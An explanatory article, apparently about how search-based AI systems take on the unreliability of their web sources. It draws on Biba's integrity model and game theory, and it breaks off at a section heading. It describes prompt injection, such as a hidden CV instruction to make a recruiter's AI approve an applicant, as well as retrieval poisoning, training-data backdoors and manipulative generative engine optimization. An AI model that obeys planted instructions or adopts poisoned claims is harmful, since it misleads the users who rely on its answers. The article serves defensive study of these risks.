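# Trust inheritance in AI systems: how search-based language models take on the weaknesses of their sources

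## How a search-based AI system turns web pages into an answer

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. On its own, it can answer only from its training. In a search-based AI system, software fetches documents from the web or a private store and adds their text to the model's input before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It underlies the AI summaries in Google Search, the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and "deep research" products, which take several minutes to produce a long report with citations.

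Such answers can be more current and specific than answers from the model's training alone. But they also depend on text written by other people, some of whom have something to sell or a reason to mislead. Trust inheritance is the claim that an answer built on outside text is no more trustworthy than that text and the people able to write it. How far the claim holds depends partly on who can put text in front of the model and how much information the model can get about them. For example, suppose someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds.

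### From the question to a list of results

The lawn question comes from Google's guide for website owners, which uses it to explain "query fan-out". The model generates several related searches at the same time, for instance on the best herbicides for lawns, on removing weeds without chemicals and on preventing weeds. Anthropic's model, Claude, also decides whether to search at all. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation, Claude searches for news, prices and other changeable facts, and answers directly where stable knowledge is enough. A question about weeds could be treated either way. Developers can use standing instructions to make Claude search more or less readily, and can cap the number of searches. Users have little influence beyond the wording of their question. Even before the model reads any source, these choices affect what it will find,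 because a search for herbicides and a search for chemical-free methods bring in different publishers with different products to sell.

Each query then goes to a search engine's index, the stored record of pages the engine has crawled. The engine chooses which publishers' pages to index and in what order to list them. Google says that its AI features use the same ranking and quality systems as ordinary Search, and that an AI answer can show a page only if it is indexed and eligible to appear with a snippet.

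A search engine assesses a page's quality and whether it is spam, but it passes little of this information to the model. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes each search result in these systems as a title, an address and a snippet. The model receives the engine's judgement of the source only through the result's position in the list. Developers using Claude have one crude way to control the sources, because Anthropic lets a request list either the domains that Claude may search or the domains that it must avoid.

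Publishing a page is only one way to get text into the search results. Write access means the ability to put text on a page, whether by owning it, editing it or commenting on it. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish an attacker who publishes new pages from one who edits existing pages, such as forum threads or encyclopedia entries. The editor has an advantage because the page already ranks well. These existing pages carry user-generated content, which is text that the public posts on platforms such as Reddit, YouTube or Wikipedia. Other people insert entries directly into the results through advertising slots or a compromised search service. Much of the effort to reach AI answers is ordinary marketing called generative engine optimization (GEO), which means shaping web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it.

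### From the list of results to the model's input

A snippet is the short text that a search engine returns with each result. The model reads it before any other content from the page, and sometimes reads nothing else. Google's *Control your snippets in search results* explains that the engine usually picks the passage that best fits the search, so one page can yield different snippets for different queries. Sometimes the engine instead uses the meta description, a summary that the publisher writes into the page's code and that visitors do not see. Publishers can also limit a snippet's length, suppress it, or keep chosen passages out of it. The engine and the publisher therefore both control what the model reads at this point, and the snippet leaves out the surrounding page, including any caveat further down.

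To read more than a search snippet, the system has to open the page. Yu and colleagues reduce this process to three actions (search, fetch and stop) and list the ways it goes wrong. One is "surface-level skimming", in which the system relies on snippets without opening the source. If the fact is not in the snippet, a skimming system rewords its query or gives up. Fetching can also fail because the page no longer exists, its content is video, or the site blocks automated readers.

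Failed fetches are common. When Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) stored real search results for their experiments in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, paywalls and blocks on scraping left them with no more than snippet-level text for about 30% of the ordinary results. These failures probably affect some kinds of sources more than others. A newspaper that pays reporters has a reason to charge readers and block scrapers, while a company selling weedkiller wants its pages to be read.

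Even when a fetch succeeds, the model usually receives the page's text without its visual design. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) notes that people judge a site partly by how it looks, but its experiments excluded appearance because most leading models at the time did not accept visual input. That limitation has since eased, and Google now describes browser agents that analyse screenshots of a page. An agent with only search and text-fetching tools still doesn't see the page as a visitor would.

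The text then enters the context window, which holds the text a model can process at once. Anthropic's basic tool loads every search result into it. With the newer versions, Claude can first write and run a short program that filters the results, which saves space but keeps some text out of the context window. Along with its content, each result includes an address, a title and the date the site was last updated, but no field for the author, the owner or the history of edits. Any information that a turf scientist wrote the lawn page therefore comes from the page itself, where anyone with write access could have typed it.

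A language model receives retrieved text in the same stream as the user's words. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a language model has no built-in division between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can label outside text and train models to give it less authority. David C argues that such measures lower the risk but do not create a boundary the model is bound to respect.

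### From the input to the answer and its links

The model writes the answer, and software attaches the citations. A citation from Anthropic's tool contains the page's address and title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. A reader who follows the link can recover everything the earlier steps discarded, though this takes some judgement.

A link in an AI answer may lead to a page that fits a sentence rather than the page the sentence came from. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that its models identify more supporting pages while they generate a response. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in generative search engines' answers. That share may well be different today.

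### Fixed collections, search agents and deep-research agents

The lawn question was handled by a search agent, a language model that issues its own web searches, reads the results and then answers. Two related designs differ from it in ways that affect trust. One is RAG over a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals. The other is the deep-research agent, which runs many rounds of searching and writes a long report with citations. The table is based on a comparison by Luo and colleagues, with search counts from Anthropic and from Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*.

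| | RAG over a fixed collection | Search agent | Deep-research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the queries | The user, whose question serves as the query | The model | A planning model and its sub-agents |
| Searches per question | One | Several: typically 1 to 3 for a single fact, 10 or more for a comparison | Tens to hundreds: about 80 for a typical Google task, up to about 160 in the larger version |
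| Who can add documents | Whoever runs the collection, and anyone whose text it takes in | Anyone with write access to a page in the search index | The same people, plus whoever wrote the files that the user supplies |

A fixed collection is often safe, but a help desk that files customers' emails in its collection lets those customers add text to it. The labels on the documents are also only as accurate as the developer's records. Anthropic's *Search results* states that citations will carry whatever source and title the developer supplied, and Anthropic's format for such a document requires only a source, a title and the text.

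When an agent runs the searches, the pages it reads can also influence its later queries. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, studied 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, in the second half of 2025. They grouped the requests into sessions and checked, each time an agent changed its query, whether the new words had already appeared in text that the service had returned. On average, 54% of them had. This overlap cannot prove that the page supplied the idea, since an agent reading about lawns would probably have thought of "herbicide" anyway. The requests also came from only 558 client addresses. Still, the result fits Luo and colleagues' observation that a distinctive feature of these systems is that text already read steers the next search. Someone who controls one early page may therefore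 influence which pages the agent finds later.

A deep-research agent adds more steps between the web page and the answer. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a loop of planning queries, acquiring knowledge, managing memory and generating the answer. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) sets out a design that divides the work among separate models. An orchestrator writes the search queries and a note on what to look for. Readers extract passages and tag each with an identifier in brackets, an aggregator merges the passages into a short report, and a writer composes the final text from those short reports. The writer therefore receives each source only as a bracketed tag on another model's summary, which has probably lost anything in the original page that might have aroused suspicion, such as a salesman's tone. An agent that runs eighty queries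 has more chances to find a bad page, but also more chances to find a good page that contradicts it.

### The cues that remain

Most current systems have no separate procedure for checking credibility. Luo and colleagues observe that they rely instead on the model's implicit sense of a source's authority, consistency and timeliness. The model has to infer reliability from a page's address, title, date and writing style. A trust signal is an observable feature used as a stand-in for reliability. Four trust signals matter most.

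Domain reputation is the standing of the site. For the lawn question, a page at a university's address seems a better bet than one at an unfamiliar shop's, and with reason: a university employs people who know the subject and would be embarrassed to get it wrong. A recent date helps for a different reason, which is that facts expire. A page from last month is more likely than one from 2009 to be right about which herbicides are still on sale. (The date in Anthropic's results records when the site was last updated, which is not quite when anyone last checked the claim.)

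Popularity includes votes, clicks and views. If a forum answer on dandelions has four hundred upvotes, many gardeners have presumably read it, some have tried it, and bad advice would have drawn complaints. The last signal is agreement. A mowing height recommended by three sites is more believable than one recommended by a single site, because people working separately seldom make the same mistake. The reasoning behind each signal is sound as long as nobody is producing the signal for its own sake.

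### False evidence and false orders

An attacker who can get text in front of the model can use that text in two ways. Retrieval poisoning means planting false or slanted text where an AI system will fetch it as evidence for its normal task, for example a page of invented test results in which one weedkiller beats all the others. Prompt injection means planting instructions meant to make the model do a different task. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's AI system approve the application. A filter that looks for commands may catch that instruction, but it will miss the invented test results because they contain no commands.

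Chen and colleagues compared planted instructions with planted false facts by hiding text in a web page's code, where a human visitor wouldn't see it. They changed only the kind of text and tested each version on 13 models with 44 questions, for 572 trials per version. The instructions succeeded in about 2 trials (0.3%) and the false facts in about 14 (2.4%). Both numbers are small, and 8 of the 14 came from a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. It does show that a model can ignore a planted instruction and still accept a planted false fact.

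Percentages like these are attack success rates, meaning the share of test cases in which the answer does what the attacker wanted. If a tester asks 40 questions about lawn care, each with a planted page among the search results, and 10 answers recommend the attacker's weedkiller, the rate is 10/40, or 25%.

The words "with a planted page among the results each time" matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has already got a page into the results, and measure what happens next. Outside the laboratory the attacker has to achieve that first, and the chance of success is a product:

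chance of a corrupted answer = chance that the model retrieves the page × chance that it adopts the claim once retrieved

If the planted page turns up for only one lawn question in ten, the 25% becomes 2.5%. Other experiments include the retrieval step, let the attacker edit a page that already ranks well, or assume that the attacker knows the exact query. Luo and colleagues argue that success rates from different studies are comparable only if each study reports what the attacker knew and could do. The rate also counts an answer that leans towards the attacker's product without recommending it as a failed attack, so Chen and colleagues score the size of the shift separately.

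## The case that an answer is only as trustworthy as its sources

The strict form of trust inheritance is older than language models. In the 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that many people could share without one user's bad data ruining another's work. Secrecy rules already controlled who could read a file, and Kenneth Biba, at the research organisation MITRE, worked on rules for who could change one. His *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) sets out several possible rules, one of which applies to search-based AI with little change.

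### The low-water mark

Biba gave every file and every running program an integrity level. A file's level reflects how much damage a malicious change to it could do, and a program's level reflects how much the authorities trust the person using it. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program may read anything, but when it reads a file with a lower level than its own, its level drops to match. From then on, it can change only files at or below the new level. For example, a "top secret" program that reads a "secret" file becomes a "secret" program and can no longer change "top secret" files. Biba proved that along any chain of programs and files, the file at the end can't have a higher level than the file at the start.

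In a search-based AI system, the model is the program, the web pages are the files it reads, and the answer is the file it writes. The rule then becomes:

trust in the answer = the lowest of (trust in source 1, trust in source 2, …, trust in source n)

If an agent answers the lawn question from nine university pages and one anonymous forum post, the answer gets the forum post's level of trust. This is stricter than taking an average because an attacker will look for whichever page is easiest to change. An average suits errors that fall at random, where one mistake among ten pages does little harm. Biba's result about chains also means that a forum post gains no trust when a blog repeats it and a well-known company's AI system summarises the blog.

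The model's own level also matters, since Biba's rule takes the lower of the program's level and the file's. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes on his work, points out that integrity differs from secrecy because a program can't leak a secret it hasn't read, but it can introduce bad information without reading any. A model that misreads a sound page or makes up a figure produces an answer worse than any of its sources.

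### Why write access limits a source's level

Biba's example was a database of transport routes between US states. Many ordinary programs would consult it, and military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. He wanted to let everyone read the database while preventing tampering. Because sabotage could do great harm, the database would get a high integrity level, and only programs at that level or above could change it.

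On the web nobody assigns levels in advance, so a reader has to judge how far to trust a page by who can change it. If only people at or above a page's level may change it, then a page open to strangers can't have a higher level than the strangers. A famous gardening forum has many readers, and any of them can post. An obscure page at a turf laboratory may have thirty readers a year, but only two staff members who can edit it. By this test the laboratory's page deserves the higher level. A single page can also contain text at more than one level, such as a newspaper article with readers' comments underneath. Biba warned that a mechanism that controls access only to whole files can't enforce a rule about parts of them, and a system that judges a whole website at once has the same problem.

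Restricting who can edit a page doesn't necessarily make it trustworthy. Biba compared integrity in a computer to integrity in a person, who sticks to a standard that may or may not be good. Strangers can't edit a weedkiller manufacturer's website, but the site is no more reliable than the manufacturer. A source's level can therefore be no higher than that of the least trustworthy person who can change its text.

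Write access also comes in degrees, because other people may undo a change. Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found volunteers revert deliberate damage within a few minutes on average. An edit that lasts four minutes will reach few live searches. A site's popularity helps indirectly by bringing people who notice and repair damage, but it gives little protection to an article that nobody watches.

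### Ten sources and the worst case

Suppose that an agent reads ten pages, and that each has a 2% chance of containing text that someone has tampered with. (The 2% is invented for the sake of the example.) If the ten chances are independent, the chance that all ten pages are clean is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The chance that at least one is bad is:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

For an agent that reads 80 pages, the figure is about 80%. The minimum rule therefore has the odd implication that more research makes an answer less trustworthy.

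Drawing on several pages protects an answer from one bad page, but mainly when the pages go bad independently. If nine pages recommend mowing high and one recommends a particular weedkiller, a sensible reader will probably discount the odd one out. If each of the ten pages has an independent 2% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 18%. A system that always followed the majority would go wrong only if at least six were bad, and the chance of that is about one in 80 million. If all ten pages sit on one platform that an intruder either controls or doesn't, the chance of any bad page falls to 2%, but in that 2% of cases all ten are bad and the majority is wrong too.

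The minimum rule sets the chance of adoption to 1 in the earlier product of retrieval and adoption. With an adoption rate of 25%, the 18% becomes about 4.6%. With the 2.4% that Chen and colleagues measured for false facts hidden in a page's code, it falls below half a percent. Because adoption rates vary a good deal and some models have resisted manipulation well, the minimum is a worst-case bound rather than a forecast. It shows how far an answer's trustworthiness can fall when nobody has checked how the model used its sources.

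An answer is only as trustworthy as its source when a single source supports the claim. This happens most easily in a data void, a question on which so little reliable text exists that a few pages can dominate the search results. Stoner, a security blogger, used a data void to get several AI systems to name him champion of a card-game tournament that never took place. When no other page contradicts a false one, the model has little to compare it with.

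Claims in long reports depend on a single source more often than the lists of sources suggest. A deep-research agent may cite 40 pages, but if each supports a different claim, none corroborates another. If each page independently has a 2% chance of having been tampered with, the chance that at least one of the 40 claims rests on a bad page is about 55%. A reader who needs all 40 claims faces that risk, compared with 2% for a reader who needs only one.

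The bound is loose when several people have independently published the same claim, or when the model can check the claim itself, as with a sum. It is also loose when an unreliable page contributes nothing to the answer. If an agent opens a forum thread, finds it useless and writes its advice from university pages, Biba's rule would still lower the answer's integrity level.

Biba acknowledged that his rule had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, because a program that reads one untrustworthy file may lose the ability to change files it needs, and can recover only by starting again. An AI agent that followed the rule would have to treat everything it wrote after reading a forum post as no more trustworthy than the post, until the user opened a new conversation.

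Biba also described looser rules, two of which resemble the main alternatives to the strict view of AI search. Under the first, a program can read anything and keep its integrity level if it checks what it reads. People who rely on search engines and models to filter out bad pages take roughly this position. Biba added that someone must verify that the program checks properly, and nobody can yet prove this for a language model. Under the second, the system blocks nothing, but it records the lowest level of information that could have gone into each file. An auditor can then refine the record by tracing which data the program actually used. Proposals to score and trace web sources work in much the same way.

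### The slower route through training data

A model's own knowledge came from training text, much of it from the web, so it isn't an independent check on what the model finds online. A page can affect an answer both when a developer collects it for training and when the model reads it in a search, perhaps years later.

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could get material into training collections. Some large collections of captioned images were lists of web addresses, so each researcher who used one had to download the pictures again. Some of the addresses were on domains that had since expired, and anyone who bought such a domain could decide what later researchers received. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two well-known collections. They bought some expired domains themselves, returned error messages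 instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have altered.

They also found that the periodic copies of Wikipedia many developers train on were made on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually repair bad edits quickly, but someone could time an edit so that the copy preserved it even if volunteers removed it from the live page minutes later.

These results are historical. The team found no evidence that anyone had carried out the domain attack, and the maintainers of six collections adopted the integrity checks it recommended. The researchers also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy, after which a model that matches pictures to text mislabelled the target picture 60% of the time. They didn't test whether a language model would come to treat a false sentence as true.

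Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later tested how much bad text an attacker would need, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The usual assumption had been a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which in this case made the model produce gibberish.

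Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which included over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to teach a model a false claim. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. An arbitrary trigger also appears in little other text, so the model gets little training to respond to it differently, whereas a false claim about a common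 herbicide has to compete with everything true that people have written about that herbicide. A false claim about something obscure has less competition and may be closer to the backdoor case.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) comes closer to the question by training models on ordinary false facts. When the researchers asked for a city, the Gemma model gave the planted answer in 11 of 12 cases and the Llama model in 1 of 12. The results also changed with the wording of the question and the scoring method. The planted facts had little effect on later decisions. On 300 boards in a card-choosing task, Gemma picked the card that matched the planted falsehood 26 times, against 8 times for a version trained on true statements. For Llama, the counts were 3 and 2. A model can evidently learn a false fact this way, but how readily seems to depend on the model, and a model that learns the fact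 doesn't necessarily act on it. Stoner predicts that future models will permanently retain his invented title, but he didn't test this, and the prediction goes well beyond the evidence here.

### Why an answer can look better than its sources

A bad source usually doesn't make an answer look bad, so readers have a hard time protecting themselves. A language model rewrites a careful university page and a careless forum post in the same even prose. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) warns that a poisoned system's output can seem coherent and well supported while reflecting the attacker's influence.

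Few readers follow the citations that would let them check an AI answer against its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to share them. In March 2025 these people made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

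Some of this difference may come from the kinds of search involved. Questions and long queries were more likely to produce a summary, and people who ask a simple question may need no further reading. Not clicking also doesn't mean that a person believed the answer. Still, with a click rate of 1%, few readers are using the citations to catch errors as they read.

The number of links may still reassure readers who don't click on them. Pew Research Center found that 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources and only 1% cited a single one. The summaries most often cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit, which together made up 15% of the sources. All three carry user-generated content, so a site's fame is a poor guide to how far to trust a given page. The three sites made up slightly more of the ordinary search results (17%), but there a person can at least see that advice comes from Reddit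 before reading it.

It is harder to establish whether people make worse decisions as a result. *The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports an early test. The researchers gave an artificial decision task with known right answers to people advised by a RAG system and to AI agents deciding on someone's behalf. In the manipulated version, they both poisoned the sources and changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, to make the model reframe the evidence. Accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for agents.

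These effects are large, but bad sources alone don't explain them. An outsider who edits a web page doesn't control the system prompt, so the experiment is closer to a case where the system's operator is dishonest and the model itself is less trustworthy, along with its sources. The finding that people did worse than agents may not generalise. In shopping tests, MIT Media Lab researchers found that agents were far more susceptible than people to changes in order, price, ratings and nudges.

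In *The Illusion of Choice*, only 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised the manipulation, even after disclosure. When new evidence arrived, 40% of people corrected their first decision, compared with 93% of agents. But the agents were worse at telling whether anything was wrong, with a false-positive rate of 48% against 30% for people. An agent may therefore be good at correcting its decisions when given better evidence, but poor at judging when to look for it.

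## Why signals of trust can be faked at a profit

People and models rely on trust signals because checking a claim directly takes time and knowledge. A seller can exploit this by producing the signal without the quality it is supposed to indicate. Doing so is profitable if the fake signal earns more than it costs to produce, a condition economists described decades before AI search existed.

### When a signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones

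In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published a model of job applicants. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but can see a degree. If able people find a degree easier to earn, there may be a level of education that only they find worth the effort. The degree then tells the employer something, even if the course taught nothing useful. More generally, a signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones when:

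cost to an honest sender ≤ gain from sending the signal < cost to a dishonest sender

On the web, signals of trust often take less work to fake than to produce honestly. An honest claim that a weedkiller kills 90% of dandelions requires test plots, a season of waiting and a count of the weeds. If a model favours pages with precise figures and doesn't check them, a liar can get the same advantage by making up the number.

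Founding a university is expensive, but a forger who wants the trust that a university's web address brings only has to pay for the cheapest imitation that the model accepts. If a plausible address and invented credentials are enough, that is roughly the price of a domain name. Chen and colleagues tested pages with both features. Their 13 models recommended the attacker's product in 14.2% of trials on average, ranging from 0% for two of the models to 27.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

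### How a known rule loses its value

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of gaming mathematically. Its opening example is a school that wants to predict which children will do well. The number of books in a child's home is a good predictor, but if the school uses it for admissions, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

The model is a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates, and a "Contestant", which sees the rule and may then change some visible features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant will make a change that turns rejection into acceptance only if it costs less than 2. The Jury's score depends on whether it judged the original features correctly, because buying books that go unread, for example, doesn't make a child a better student.

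Suppose 80 of 100 good pages and 10 of 100 bad ones carry some mark of quality. A page with the mark then has an 89% chance of being good (80 out of 90). If the owners of 70 more bad pages learn that search systems reward the mark and buy it, 80 good pages and 80 bad ones will carry it, and the chance falls to 50%, the same as for a page picked at random. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

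Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. AI search makes this easy, since anyone can ask a question and see which product the system recommends. One rewriting method, CORE, relies on such feedback. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared CORE's product pages for a test. When ChatGPT failed to rank a page first, they used its rankings to guide further revisions, without needing to know how ChatGPT worked.

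### What a faked recommendation might earn

Suppose that people ask an AI system 2,000 questions a month about weedkillers, and that a seller can raise the chance of being recommended by 30 percentage points with a misleading page. One reader in a hundred who sees the recommendation buys the product, and the seller makes $40 on each sale. (All these numbers are invented.) The extra income is:

2,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 × $40 = $240 a month

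A domain costs about $12 a year. Writing the page takes some labour, but a language model can draft it in minutes.

The page remains profitable under much less favorable assumptions. If it turns up in only a tenth of the searches, it still earns $24 a month. The assumption that 1% of readers buy may be the most optimistic, given how few people click on links in AI summaries. If only 1% click and one in 50 of those buys, the income drops to $4.80 a month, which is still several times the cost of the domain. Even a topic with 20 questions a month would bring in about $29 a year on the original assumptions, so filling a data void can be profitable.

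Faking agreement between sites costs slightly more than faking an institution. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when more sites made the claim, but repeating one site made no difference, so a forger needs several domains. Three apparently unrelated pages succeeded in 24.8% of trials on average, about 10 points more than the single page posing as an institution. At the prices in the example, those extra points are worth about $85 a month, and the two extra domains cost $24 a year.

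Making domains ten times more expensive would make little difference, but the scheme would lose money if the signal required a real agronomist at $2,000 a month. The seller would also lose money if a search engine removed the page within a day and a half and made the seller start again with a new domain, because the page earns $8 a day.

A penalty can also make faking unprofitable if the seller has something to lose. Suppose an established company earns $5,000 a month from honest search traffic, and faking creates a 5% chance each month of losing a month of that traffic. The expected penalty is $250, slightly more than the $240 gain. The same penalty wouldn't deter someone who registered a site last week and will abandon it next month, because the site has no honest traffic to lose.

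### When competitors do the same

The $240 assumes that rivals stay honest. Suppose instead that two weedkiller makers compete for the same 2,000 questions, and each starts with a 50% chance of being recommended. If one manipulates the system, its chance rises to 80% and the other's falls to 20%. If both do, the model becomes wary and recommends each only 35% of the time. With the same invented sales figures, their monthly earnings are:

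| | B stays honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | A $400, B $400 | A $160, B $640 |
| **A manipulates** | A $640, B $160 | A $280, B $280 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by manipulating, and the same is true of B. So both manipulate and earn $280, when they could have earned $400 if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) built web pages for invented products and asked commercial AI search engines to choose among these and real products. Manipulative text on a page raised an invented camera's recommendation rate in Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from established brands. Nestaas and colleagues disclosed the tests to the companies in March 2024.

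They then had four products compete and varied how many of the product pages contained manipulative text. Each owner had an incentive to add such text no matter how many others already had, but as manipulation spread, all the products were recommended less often. Claude 3 Opus, answering through the search engine Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages were manipulated. In a similar test with news plugins (add-ons a model can use to get news), Claude went back to a neutral plugin or chose none once several of the others were manipulative.

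These results are dated, since Microsoft added protections after the disclosure and the models are several generations old. Many of the attacks were planted instructions, which did very poorly in Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests. The researchers also told the search engines to look at their website, so they didn't test whether the engines would have found the pages on their own.

The incentive to compete doesn't depend on those particular attacks. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) simulated more and more sites adopting honest rewriting methods. Early adopters gained, but their advantage shrank towards zero as everyone else caught up. Honest competitors end up roughly where they began, except that they have had to do the rewriting, while the manipulators in the 2024 tests ended up worse off. Martinez (2026) notes in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that the 2024 experiments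 don't establish which outcome the open web will reach.

### From honest optimization to deception

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is the honest version of this competition. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the field in *GEO* and reported its best-known result, a visibility gain of "up to 40%". They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question, rewrote one of the five, and measured the share of the answer's words that cited it, giving more weight to earlier sentences. Adding quotations raised the share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

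Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references to each, the page Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the top one lost 30.3%. They thought this would help small businesses that can't compete with large companies in ordinary search, but it would help a forger with a new website just as much.

Martinez points out that the 40% doesn't measure whether a search engine would find the page or whether anyone would click on it, because the page was already among the five. In a later test, *C-SEO Bench*, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, according to Martinez. *SAGEO Arena*, a 2026 test that included the retrieval step, found that rewriting a page's main text made the final answer about 6% less likely to cite it.

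Kong and colleagues retested GEO methods on live web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, one original and five produced with different GEO methods. The specifications were the same across versions, but the descriptions and reviews differed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok read the pages and ranked them. If the text had made no difference, each version would have come first about 17% of the time. CORE's version came first for 66% to 76% of brands. The version with added statistics, a method from the 2023 study, came first for only 5% to 11%, though its average rank was better than the original's on all three systems.

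Some GEO gains therefore persist on live pages, but they vary greatly between methods and models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same texts directly, ranked CORE's version last on average and most often put the original first. Kong and colleagues also supplied the pages' addresses, so the experiment doesn't show that any of these methods would make a page easier to find.

The statistics method also shows how optimization shades into deception. Its instructions let the rewriting model use hypothetical data, and an automated check flagged all 80 of its descriptions for numbers that the product specifications didn't support. Martinez proposes four tests for honest optimization:

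- The facts and qualifications remain true after the rewrite.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page contains no hidden commands to the model.
- The page discloses its commercial purpose and treats competitors fairly.

A weedkiller company that adds trial results passes if the results are real and fails if it made them up. Other cases are harder to judge. Nestaas and colleagues observe that models favour text that closely matches the user's question, so a shop may do well by describing its phones in the same superlatives that a customer uses, even if they're false. Ordinary search optimization also encourages site owners to match their text to what people search for. Somebody therefore has to check whether the claims are true to tell an honest shop from a dishonest one, and trust signals were supposed to save that work.

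### What makes faking more expensive

Search companies can make one kind of faking unprofitable by penalizing it, but sellers can still try another. Kong and colleagues used a check on the numbers in product descriptions and moved every page it flagged below the unflagged ones. The statistics method's share of first places fell to zero, but CORE kept its lead because the check had flagged only one of its 80 descriptions. The check ignored the reviews, which the methods had also rewritten.

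It is better to check for features that a forger can't change without defeating the forgery's purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested this idea on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to a malicious site makes it useless. Their method accounted for how much each change would hurt the spammer, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only slightly. Similarly, a page written to sell a weedkiller has to name the product, so its commercial interest is hard to hide completely.

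But the seller can put the promotion on somebody else's page. Nestaas and colleagues found that text on one page could make Bing favour a different website. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% or more when the text was on the promoted page itself. However, in 80% of the successful cases, the answer didn't mention the page that contained the text. To punish the seller, a search company would have to find that page and then connect it to the seller.

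Another option is to raise the threshold for the signal. In the school example, suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 50 books, and parents would pay the price of 30 books for a place. The school can ask for 80. Families with more than 50 will buy the rest, and families with fewer will find it too expensive. The rule sorts families correctly again, but many of the families the school wanted must buy books they won't read.

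*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a rule harder to game also widens the gap in how hard it is for disadvantaged and advantaged groups to meet it. Martinez raises a similar concern about AI search, where a strict filter against promotional text may penalise small publishers who describe their products honestly. A national garden chain can pay for whatever proof of quality a search engine requires, but a local nursery with better advice about lawns may not be able to.

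## The case that search engines and models filter out bad sources

A fake page benefits its maker only if a search engine retrieves it and a model relies on it. Optimists about AI search argue that this seldom happens, because the search engine and the model filter out bad pages in different ways. Search companies have fought spam for decades, and their ranking systems can use evidence that readers rarely check, such as which sites link to a page. A capable model then reads the remaining pages. It has already learned a good deal about most subjects, can detect that a much-praised product has no history, and can search again when something looks odd.

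If the two filters work independently, their effects multiply. A search engine that drops 99% of bad pages and a model that rejects 90% of the rest would together let through one bad page in a thousand. An answer could then be more trustworthy than most of the pages behind it, just as a good newspaper is more reliable than the people who call in tips. Biba's minimum rule would apply only to a reader that believes everything it reads.

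### How much spam the search stage removes

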